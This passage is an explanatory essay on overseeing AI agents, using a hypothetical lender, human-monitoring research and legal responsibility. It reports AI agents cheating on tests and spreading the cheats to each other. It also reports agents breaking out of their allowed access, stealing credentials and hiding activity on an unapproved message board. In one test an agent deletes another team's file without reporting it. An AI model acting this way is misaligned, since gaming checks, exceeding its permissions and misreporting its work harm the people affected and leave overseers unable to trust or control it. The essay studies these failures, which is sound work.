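The result does not hold for every model. Claude Sonnet 4 had a similarly large gap, but the gap nearly disappeared with Opus 4.5 in two of the three settings. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for the two OpenAI models they tried. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in a team, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send its emails properly. The study is good evidence that a company cannot infer how a team will behave from tests of one agent, but because all five models were old by late 2026, it is weak evidence about how today's teams behave.

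It also complicates Christiano's picture. The single agents were given a profit target but often declined to pursue it by harmful means. Training had given them standards that no business score included, although those standards held up less well when the job was divided into parts.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

If one agent finds a dishonest way to raise a score, others may learn it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments, using programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Agents had instructions not to write code to get around the test, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. The study counted agents as cheating if they wrote such code anyway.

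When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions and told them that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In the first round, while the record was still empty, 33% cheated. The sentence about acceptance seems to have caused the increase. Of 68 single agents who read it, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not read it. Once the record showed an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

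In one experiment, catching the cheat did not stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer read each submission and let through only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agents saw the rejected code in the record, and 59 of 172 still cheated. This is plausibly because the record showed them the only method that passed the test, even though it was marked as rejected.

The timing of a warning also mattered. A warning from an honest teammate in the group chat limited cheating to 20% when the record had no verdict on the cheat, but 82% cheated despite the same warning when the record already showed the cheat as accepted.

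Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but on another, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Agents could carry the habit of cheating into their next task. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new problem's record was empty. Of the agents whose first record had also been empty, 32% cheated on the new problem. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. The lender might therefore limit the spread of cheating by starting new agents often.

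These rates don't show how often agents cheat at ordinary work. Honest code could never pass the tests, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the 17 experiments, and 14 of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. Results also varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

Evidence from real incidents is less clear. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer of a cybersecurity test. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already exploring how to cheat. If so, the board may have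 encouraged only agents that were already considering cheating.

### How often agents cheat

The safety company Gray Swan tests many models on the same tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Faisal reports rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

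In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Free space increased, so anyone who checked only that number would have called the job a success.

Small differences between models mean little, since the uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance, and a company choosing a model should care about it. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

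An average can also hide where the cheating happens. A rate of 0.8% could come from an agent that cheats in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. If that scenario resembled checking payslips, even the best model on the list would be a serious problem for the lender.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because the AI monitor it uses to read through a model's reasoning and actions may miss some cases. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The institute also warns, according to The Decoder, that even a constant rate of cheating could do more harm as models find cheats that are harder to detect.

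A measured cheating rate is also a metric, and developers now have a reason to lower it. It can fall because models cheat less or because they cheat in ways testers miss. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so they stay out of training data. This removes one way to improve the score without improving the model.

### When more metrics, hidden metrics and audits help

A sensible company would use more than one metric, and extra metrics help if their errors are independent. Suppose the lender has nine projections of each policy's profit, with independent errors and σE = 3 for each. Their average has σE = 3/√9 = 1, so the winning policy is again worth about $2.3 million instead of $1.0 million.

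The benefit shrinks quickly if the metrics share a source. If half of the variance in each error is common to all nine projections, perhaps because they all use the same agent-written records, the error in their average is √5, or about 2.24. The winner is then worth about $1.3 million, and adding more such projections would never raise that above $1.4 million. The lender would do better with a figure from another source, such as repayments recorded by another bank or calls to applicants it turned down.

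Measuring the winning policy again helps even more, because it came first partly through a lucky error that a new test won't repeat. If the lender tried the policy on a random group of applicants, the trial would on average show a gain of $1.0 million instead of the predicted $10.2 million. But defaults can take years to appear. And if the agents are allowed to run a thousand policies through the trial and keep the best, they will be optimizing for the trial result, and luck will again inflate the winner's score.

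Hidden metrics work for the same reason, as long as agents don't discover them. Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes tests the agents haven't seen. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in programming tasks so that a computer can detect when an agent uses one. The lender could do the same with invented applications, for instance by letting an agent mark a payslip as checked without opening it. This would catch agents that take the planted shortcut, but not those that use one nobody thought to plant. It would also stop working once agents could tell the invented applications from real ones.

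Random audits need no guess about what the cheat will look like. If 80 of the lender's 10,000 daily decisions involved cheating, the chance that a random sample of 200 would include at least one is

1 − 0.992²⁰⁰ ≈ 80%

on any given day, and more than 99.9% over a working week. If only one decision a day were dishonest, the chance would be 2%, and the staff would wait fifty working days on average for it to turn up in the sample. Random audits are therefore good at finding common faults and poor at finding rare ones. If a single bad decision could cost millions, the lender should also read every case above a certain size, and keep some random checks below it in case agents learn where the line is.

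An audit that comes after approval may be too late to contain a cheat. In one of Vaid's experiments, the shared record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat and penalised the agent responsible. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, but most agents still copied the cheat. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting the cheat from the record would work better.

Audits also depend on honest records, and the evidence on this is fairly encouraging. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its authority and deceived someone. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased its logs in any of these cases, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. In five of them, however, the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on a closer look.

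## What people can catch when they monitor AI work

Audits and honest logs only help if somebody reads them well. A person who monitors AI work has to notice that something looks odd, understand what it means, decide to act, and act before the harm becomes permanent. Each step depends on the one before, so the failures compound. If a monitor gets each step right 80% of the time once the earlier ones have gone right, the whole sequence works only

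0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41%

of the time. A company can therefore have good alarms, capable engineers and a working off switch, and still respond too late.

### Ten bad decisions among 10,000

Suppose that ten of the lender's 10,000 daily decisions are seriously wrong, for instance because an agent has taken a yearly income for a monthly one. The twenty employees read 200 cases at random, so each wrong decision has a 2% chance of being among them. The chance that the sample contains at least one is

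1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

Staff can read a file and still miss the fault in it. If they recognise a serious fault half the time, each wrong decision has a 1% chance of being caught, and the chance of catching at least one of the day's ten falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Over a year of 250 working days, the agents make 2,500 serious errors and the staff catch about 25. Teaching the staff to recognise every fault would bring the daily chance back to 18%, the same gain as hiring twenty more people with the staff's present skills.

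Choosing the cases better helps more than either. Suppose a risk score, based on signs such as a mismatch between payslip and bank statement, flags the 1,000 most suspicious decisions each day, and these include eight of the ten serious errors. If the staff take all 200 of their cases from this group, they read a fifth of it. They still miss half the errors they see, so each of the eight has a 10% chance of being caught. The chance of catching at least one is now 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%.

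All of this depends on the score measuring the right signs. If the agents start making a new kind of error that the score does not detect, staff who read only the cases it flags as suspicious will not see it.

| How the staff choose 200 cases | Chance of catching an error if the score picks out eight of the ten | Chance if the score picks out none |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 10% | 10% |
| All from the 1,000 most suspicious | 57% | 0% |
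| 150 from the most suspicious, 50 from the rest | 47% | 3% |

The mixed approach gives up ten percentage points on days when the score works well, but it would let the staff discover the score's blind spot, which they would otherwise never find, after about seven weeks on average.

### Why readers miss errors

If one case in a thousand is seriously wrong, an employee who reads ten random cases a day will see one about once every hundred working days. People are bad at spotting rare things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in simulated baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

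People also miss more the longer they watch. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small, regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. Over a two-hour session, they missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Lisanne Bainbridge drew on this work in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then ask the same operator to watch it for hours in case it goes wrong, which people do poorly.

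People monitor a machine less well when it nearly always works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a flight simulator while an automatic system, which sometimes failed, monitored the engine gauges. Volunteers caught about a third of the failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. They caught nearly all the failures when watching the gauges was their only task. The lender's employees also answer telephones and watch three figures, so they are closer to the volunteers with several tasks.

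People also tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency researchers call automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with reliable gauges. Some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention a real problem, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended a wrong action that the gauges contradicted, its users followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

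In their review of this research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found automation bias in experts as well as beginners and in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that neither training nor instructions reliably prevented it. Most of the studies used simulators and dials, and reviewing a loan file allows more thought than reading a gauge.

A more recent trial with language models found a similar effect. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a course in using AI, six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors who saw only sound advice. Because all the doctors received advice, the trial doesn't show how they would have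 done alone.

So the assumption that the lender's readers recognise half of all serious faults is not especially pessimistic. The lender could measure the true figure by including one invented case with a known error among the ten each employee reads a day, much as airports add pictures of weapons to the X-rays of real luggage. This would take up a tenth of the reading time. It would also make errors a hundred times as common in what employees read, which should keep them more alert.

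### Losing the skill to judge

Bainbridge also argued that skills fade when people don't use them, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may no longer have the skills to take over when it fails. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice. She saw another problem, which practice would not solve. If a company uses a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person has no sound basis for overruling it and has, in her words, "been given an impossible task".

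Doctors may already be losing skill in this way. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies, in which a doctor looks through the bowel for growths that could become cancer, at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point them out. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors, all highly experienced, found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop, but a loss of six percentage points within months is large enough to take seriously.

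Newcomers may never acquire the skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 software developers complete tasks with a programming library they did not know. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz shortly afterwards, the developers with AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which is the skill a company needs from people who review AI's code. Developers who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who let it do the work. The quiz covered only one short session, so it does not show how skills change over a career.

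In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) call a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance is justified "calibration debt". People's trust grows with each week that passes without trouble, and severe failures may be too rare to correct it. At the lender, an employee who has opened no seriously wrong case in a hundred days has no reason from experience to read the next case closely.

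### What OpenAI's staff saw between May and July

None of these experiments involved people who monitor AI agents for a living. OpenAI's staff did, and the events of summer 2026 are the best-documented case of how professional monitors can fail. The agents that swapped messages on an unapproved board during a cybersecurity test also got onto the internet without permission and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The staff had several chances to understand what was happening.

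The first came around 26 May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using an earlier version of that board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. This was more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the people who would lead the response in July either did not hear what the team had seen or did not take it in.

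On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. According to OpenAI's technical report, the people on call traced it to a hacking test and to the message board, and advised that the test could continue. A hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity, which may be why the alert did not seem unusual.

Then, on 4 July, a piece of shared software that the agents had been using crashed. This time the responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it. Within two days they took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, closed the weakness they had found and reported it to the software's maker. The work was competent, but it addressed the wrong problem. The leaders of the response still did not know about the message board or grasp why it mattered, and rebuilding the software wiped the board only by accident. Testing resumed on 7 July,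 and by the next day the agents had a new board.

The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face found the intruder itself, largely with its own AI, and reported this on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's staff started to look in the right place only after another alert on 19 July. On 20 July, 55 days after the sighting in May, they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

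After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI still had to stop the agents, which is harder when nobody has a complete list of what is running. It began halting the tests soon after the alert, and by 23 July it had reports that everything running on that family of models was shut down. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the incident as engineers seeing unauthorised traffic in May and not understanding its wider significance until an audit in July. In OpenAI's longer record, the failure looks less like a single oversight. The May team noticed the traffic but understanding of what it meant did not spread, the June responders understood part of the problem and decided to carry on, and the July responders acted decisively on an incomplete diagnosis.

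Each of these looks easier in hindsight than it was. A team that gets fifty false alarms for every real one will learn to let things run, and often it will be right to. OpenAI judged this slightly differently in its two accounts, writing in the technical report that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response and in the shorter public account that they "should have".

Only a handful of the agents considered telling OpenAI, and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). People could not read everything afterwards either. Three outside researchers had six days to review over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million message board entries, according to Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026). Even if they had divided up only the 70,000 or so messages and files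 the agents exchanged and read for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds for each. They had an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident do much of the reading.

### Pausing before anyone is sure

OpenAI already had software that checks its models' chains of thought for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is probably true, and the warning would have been useful. But the alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and the people who received it let the test continue.

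A change in the burden of proof may therefore matter more. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Previously, the activity continued unless someone was convinced it was dangerous.

The lender can see why this makes sense by putting prices on the two mistakes. Suppose that pausing its agents for a day costs $50,000 in lost business, and that letting a real fault run costs $2 million. Pausing pays whenever the chance that the fault is real exceeds

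50,000 / 2,000,000 = 2.5%

An employee who thinks that an alert is "probably nothing" may be right nine times in ten and should still stop the agents, because the one real problem could do more harm than nine needless pauses. The person on call rarely makes this comparison, because the disruption from a needless pause is easier to see than the harm that a pause prevented.

OpenAI's rule also has a gap, because it covers only alerts that a person or system has already graded as severe. The responders on 27 June might not have graded theirs as severe.

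Outsiders disagree about what mainly failed in the incident. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up, says the immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel worries more that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery about models.

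The record supports Tucker and colleagues on what the staff did. The signs were visible, and a better-organised company could have put them together in June. The panel worries more about the next incident than this one. Staff at OpenAI misread the signals they had, and agents that were better at hiding would leave them fewer signals.

### Fictional human oversight

A company can also keep a person formally in charge of checking the machine when that person no longer has the capacity to question what it recommends. Monitoring of this kind, which Kasneci and Kasneci call "fictional human oversight", has almost no chance of working.

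Suppose the lender announces that a person approves every loan decision, and gives the job to its twenty employees. Each employee now has 500 decisions a day and 58 seconds for each, down from 48 minutes. Every decision has 100 logged actions behind it, so they have about half a second per action. They will approve nearly everything, and the lender will have less oversight than when they read 2% of decisions properly, even though it can truthfully report that a human reviewed 100% of them.

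Kasneci and Kasneci offer a perspective and do not estimate how common this is, but their criticism is specific enough to test. They say a reviewer may lack time, evidence or authority. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, add expertise. They argue that "meaningful human control", an idea from debates on autonomous weapons, requires people to understand how a system reaches its decisions and be able to correct it effectively. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also require independence, so that nobody's pay or promotion depends on giving approval.

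Planted errors would test whether the lender's staff have the expertise to check the agents' work. To measure the time checking takes, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI developers publish how long it takes to build something and how long it takes to check it. The lender's agents produce in one day what its staff would need fifty days to read. No company has to close such a gap completely, but if the ratio rose from fifty to a hundred in a year, that would be a warning the lender could not get from its profit and defaults.

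An employee who sees only the agent's summary of a payslip can check whether it sounds sensible, but needs the payslip itself to check whether the summary is true. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend showing reviewers the exact passages behind each claim and keeping evidence separate from inference. They also want reviewers to justify important decisions in their own words. That would slow down someone who approves out of habit, though a bored employee can paste the same justification every time. Explanations written by the AI are a weaker remedy, since the studies Kasneci and Kasneci cite found that these do not reliably stop people from accepting wrong advice.

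It is hard to verify that staff have the authority their job descriptions give them. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a power to stop the AI that nobody has used or tested as "a claim, not a fact", and consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge the most informative figure. If the lender's staff overturn only one decision in a thousand, either the agents make very few errors or the staff are missing them. Planting errors can show which is true, because attentive staff would still overturn those decisions.

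The people in real cases lacked different things. The employee at Andon Market who could not take a customer's money knew what was wrong and lacked only the authority to fix it. OpenAI's responders on 27 June had experts, two weeks and the standing to advise on whether to stop the test. More authority would not have helped them, because they did not know the significance of what colleagues had seen a month earlier.

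### The case for taking people out

Some critics would rather remove the human reviewer. Paul Cheek, who teaches entrepreneurship at MIT, argues in his book *No One Works Here* that the companies most likely to fall behind are those that keep a person in the loop for decisions "that a machine could have made yesterday". But he adds, "That doesn't mean all decisions", in the excerpt in MIT Sloan's *'No One Works Here' urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*, so the dispute is about which decisions need a person.

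The lender's figures partly support Cheek. If each of the twenty employees costs $80,000 a year, random reading costs $1.6 million and catches 25 serious errors. That is $64,000 per error, which makes no sense for a $5,000 loan. If the risk score works well, the same staff would catch about 200 errors a year at $8,000 each, which is easier to defend but still too much for the smallest loans.

Human review can also make decisions worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. As AI improves, it will be better than people at more decisions, unless the reviewer knows something that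 the AI does not.

Cheek treats a useless reviewer as a reason to let the machine decide alone, but Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, treats it as a reason to ask whether the machine should be deciding at all. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them. Green argues that the requirement then does harm, because it reassures the public and lets an agency justify adopting a faulty system by pointing to a safeguard that does not work. He would have the agency show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the task and that evidence supports the proposed form of human oversight.

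Green's argument is stronger when a company's errors harm someone else. The lender gains from a faster decision, but the applicant it wrongly refuses is harmed, so competition will not by itself push the lender toward the right amount of review. A growing number of laws require human oversight for this reason, but they encourage the pretense of oversight that Green describes if they require only that a person be present. Cheek's argument is stronger for frequent, small and reversible decisions, because a person who clicks through thousands of them protects nobody.

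Cheek's argument also leaves out the other benefits of reading cases besides catching errors. When cases are picked at random, the lender's staff read 50,000 a year and recognise 25 serious errors. Once planted cases have shown what share the readers miss, those 25 are enough for a rough estimate of how often the agents make serious errors. Reading also keeps the staff able to judge cases. A company that stops it saves $1.6 million but gradually loses the people who could tell whether stopping was a mistake.

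Liu and Xu, like Kasneci and Kasneci, would sort decisions by risk, leaving routine ones to the AI and putting a person in charge of the most dangerous. The lender's rule that staff read every very large loan would then also cover steps the lender cannot undo, such as selling a borrower's home, and staff would read these decisions before they take effect. If the rule covered 100 decisions a day, staff would have time to read 100 of the other 9,900.

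## Who is responsible when no one understood the decision

It is hard to say who should answer for a harmful decision that the lender's staff neither read nor could have explained. People normally deserve blame only if they knew, or should have known, what was happening and could have prevented it. A responsibility gap arises when a harm occurs and nobody had both the knowledge and the control.

The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (2004) by Andreas Matthias. He assumes that people are responsible for an action only if they know the facts surrounding it and can freely choose among alternatives based on them. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to its operator through a manual, whether written or simply understood. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

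Matthias argues that neither the maker nor the operator has enough control over a machine that learns as it works. The maker cannot predict what it will do, because its behaviour depends partly on what it meets after the sale, and learning by trial and error makes some mistakes unavoidable. The operator cannot supervise a machine that has better information or works too fast, such as a system that runs sixteen lifts in a ninety-storey building. If that system strands an executive on the 34th floor and the company loses money, it would be unjust to blame either the maker or the operator. Society must either give up these machines, which Matthias thinks most people would not accept, or accept that no one can justly be blamed for such losses.

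The lender fits this description fairly well. Developers usually stop training a language model before they release it, so the agents may not learn from each case as Matthias's lifts do. But they still handle kinds of applicants nobody foresaw, and they log a million actions a day, far more than twenty people can supervise. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents in general. Users, developers and the companies that deploy an agent all lack complete control of it, and the law cannot hold the agent itself responsible.

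Complete control is too strict a requirement, though. Courts hold hospitals liable for their surgeons' mistakes even though hospitals do not completely control them. Matthias's standard of knowledge is also too strict for some harms. In a note, he accepts that people can predict a learning machine's behavior statistically, but he dismisses such predictions because they cannot rule out any particular error. That reasoning is fair for the maker of the lift, but some harms are themselves statistical. The lender can know that its agents refuse one group far more often than another without knowing why they refused any single applicant.

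Other philosophers disagree about how much the gap matters. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) contrasts fatalists, who think nothing can close it, with deflationists, who think existing institutions can handle it. Goetze takes a middle position, proposing that people take responsibility for machines they are closely tied to, much as parents answer for a child's behaviour.

### Someone chose to use the system

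A more direct reply is that somebody freely decided the lender would use agents it could not understand, and that person had both knowledge and control at the time. Matthias allows for something like this in another note, which says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly warning of their dangers. He calls this "a different point", but it is close to the main point for a company run by AI.

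The law often holds a company responsible for an AI agent's decision even when no one understood it. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that courts ask whether someone could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. There have been enough public cases of agents exceeding their instructions that a company deploying one should know it might happen again, so the agent's unpredictability is part of the risk the company accepted. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

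Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) note in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that people are not automatically liable whenever an agent or a tool they chose goes wrong. Liability depends on which risks they could foresee and what precautions they took. If a lender spent six months testing its agents on past applications, and a flaw that the model's developer never disclosed still caused harm, the decision to deploy them may have been reasonable. It would be fair to make the company pay, since it keeps the profits, but harder to say that any person did wrong.

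The reply also applies only to the people who approved the agents, a group that may include the directors but not an employee who joined last spring.

Blaming people only for what they knew would give them a reason not to look. Reed and colleagues observe that a company that monitors its AI closely produces evidence against itself, while one that barely looks can plausibly say it did not know. The law has to treat a failure to look as a fault in its own right. If it does, the gap in responsibility shrinks to cases in which even a careful company could not have discovered the danger.

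### The employee who takes the blame

When an automated system fails, the wrong person sometimes gets the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of such a system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest employee takes the blame, despite having had little control over the system, and this protects the system's reputation.

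One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane began to stall. At one point its angle was so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. The warning then came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus had already begun replacing this type of sensor but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

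The courts took much longer to look beyond the pilots. In 2023 a French court acquitted Air France and Airbus, finding some imprudence but no certain causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The companies had blamed pilot error, but in May 2026 an appeal court held them "solely and entirely responsible", as Arab News reported in *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). The court fined each company the maximum of €225,000, less than €1,000 for each person who died. Air France said it would appeal, according to Statement's *Air France and Airbus Found Guilty over Fatal 2009 Rio Crash* (2026).

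In another of Elish's cases, the blame stayed with the employee. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's own automatic braking was switched off while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) reports that Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

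Vasquez deserved some blame, though perhaps not as much as she received. She was on her phone, and federal investigators named her inattention as the main cause, according to IoT World Today's *Uber Driver Pleads Guilty in Self-Driving Crash*. But Uber had assigned one person to watch a machine that rarely needed help, a job people are known to do badly. Her lawyers pointed out that Uber had not required a second employee in the car.

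Elish does not think every automated failure creates a crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on its manufacturer. The technicians' only sign of a fault was that some patients felt pain. The public did not hear about the accidents until about two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the software. Elish suggests that operators are more exposed to blame when an accident attracts attention at once and they seem to have had a chance to stop it. The lender would expose its staff in this way if it had each of them formally approve 500 decisions a day.

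### A lender that discriminates while its figures improve

Suppose 1,000 of the lender's 10,000 daily applicants belong to an ethnic minority, and the agents have been approving 60% of applicants from every group. The agents then start refusing most people who regularly send money abroad, because their records take longer to check and they default slightly more often. Most of these people belong to the minority, whose approval rate falls to 30%. The agents lend the money to other applicants instead. Most of the people they now refuse would have repaid, and the lender could have identified those who would from the applicants' own records, so it has no lawful excuse.

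All three figures on the dashboard improve. If 6% of loans to the minority and 4% of other loans default, the overall default rate falls from 4.2% to 4.1%. Profit rises because the lender has fewer defaults and spends less on checks. Complaints fall because slow checks had caused many of them, and applicants who get a quick refusal cannot see who was approved. Over six months, or 125 working days, the agents refuse 37,500 people they would previously have approved.

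The manager could have noticed the change by combining the cases that employees read. Each employee reads ten cases a day, about one of them from the minority. In a week, an employee who used to see two out of five such applicants refused now sees three or four refused, a change small enough to be chance. But the twenty employees together read about 100 cases from the minority in a week, with 70 refusals instead of the usual 40. Chance would almost never produce that difference. With the records of all 10,000 decisions, a single day would be enough to detect it.

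The lender would have to know which applicants belong to the minority. American lenders are generally not allowed to ask about race for loans other than mortgages, but they can estimate it from names and addresses. The lender does not need to understand how the agents decide.

| | What they knew | What they could have done | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Ten files a day, in which each refusal looked plausible | Report anything odd | Careful reading and honest reporting |
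| Manager | That nobody was comparing approval rates between groups | Make the comparison and pause the agents | Failing to look for the pattern |
| Directors | That three figures were improving | Require regular reports on discrimination | Having no way to learn whether the company was breaking lending law |
| Company | Everything in its records, though nobody had put it together | All of the above | Compensation and penalties |
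| Model's developer | The model's general weaknesses, but perhaps not this use | Test for bias and disclose known flaws | Flaws it hid or carelessly missed |

The analysts are the people most likely to become a moral crumple zone. In six months, they would read about 750 of the extra refusals and let them stand, so a company that wanted to blame them could point to their names on the files. But they would see those cases one at a time and have no power to change the lending policy. The manager would have the authority to compare the cases and would not need advanced skills to do it.

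The company can be liable even if none of these people is to blame. British law, for example, prohibits practices that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage without justification, even if no one intended it. In the United States, the federal government has pulled back since 2025 from enforcing liability based on effects alone, so the outcome there would depend more on state law and on evidence of intent.

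The Dutch tax authority used an automated score that marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. Reed and colleagues report that the tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate and that the fault lay in a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it.

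The developer's share is harder to settle. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how each customer will use them, and customers know how they will use a model but not its weaknesses. If the lender built its own system on a general model, most of the responsibility should stay with the lender. A developer that sells a finished lending system is closer to the decisions. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an American court let a claim proceed on the theory that a company selling AI software to screen job applicants had acted as the employers' agent. Blycha and colleagues also cite California's case against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, which alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested powerful models without adequate safeguards. The case could clarify what precautions a developer owes the public, though it concerns hacking rather than biased decisions.

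### What directors must try to find out

The directors' responsibility depends on company law, which for many large American companies is Delaware's. Delaware directors owe their duty of oversight to the company, and shareholders usually enforce it by suing on the company's behalf. If they win, the damages go to the company, so the refused applicants would need a separate claim.

Directors' duty to oversee their company takes its modern form from *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after its employees allegedly rewarded doctors for referring patients. The court said directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for getting important information to them. Under later rulings, directors are liable if they made no attempt to set up such a system, or set one up and then consciously ignored it. Overseeing the company badly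 is not enough to make them liable, so these claims rarely succeed.

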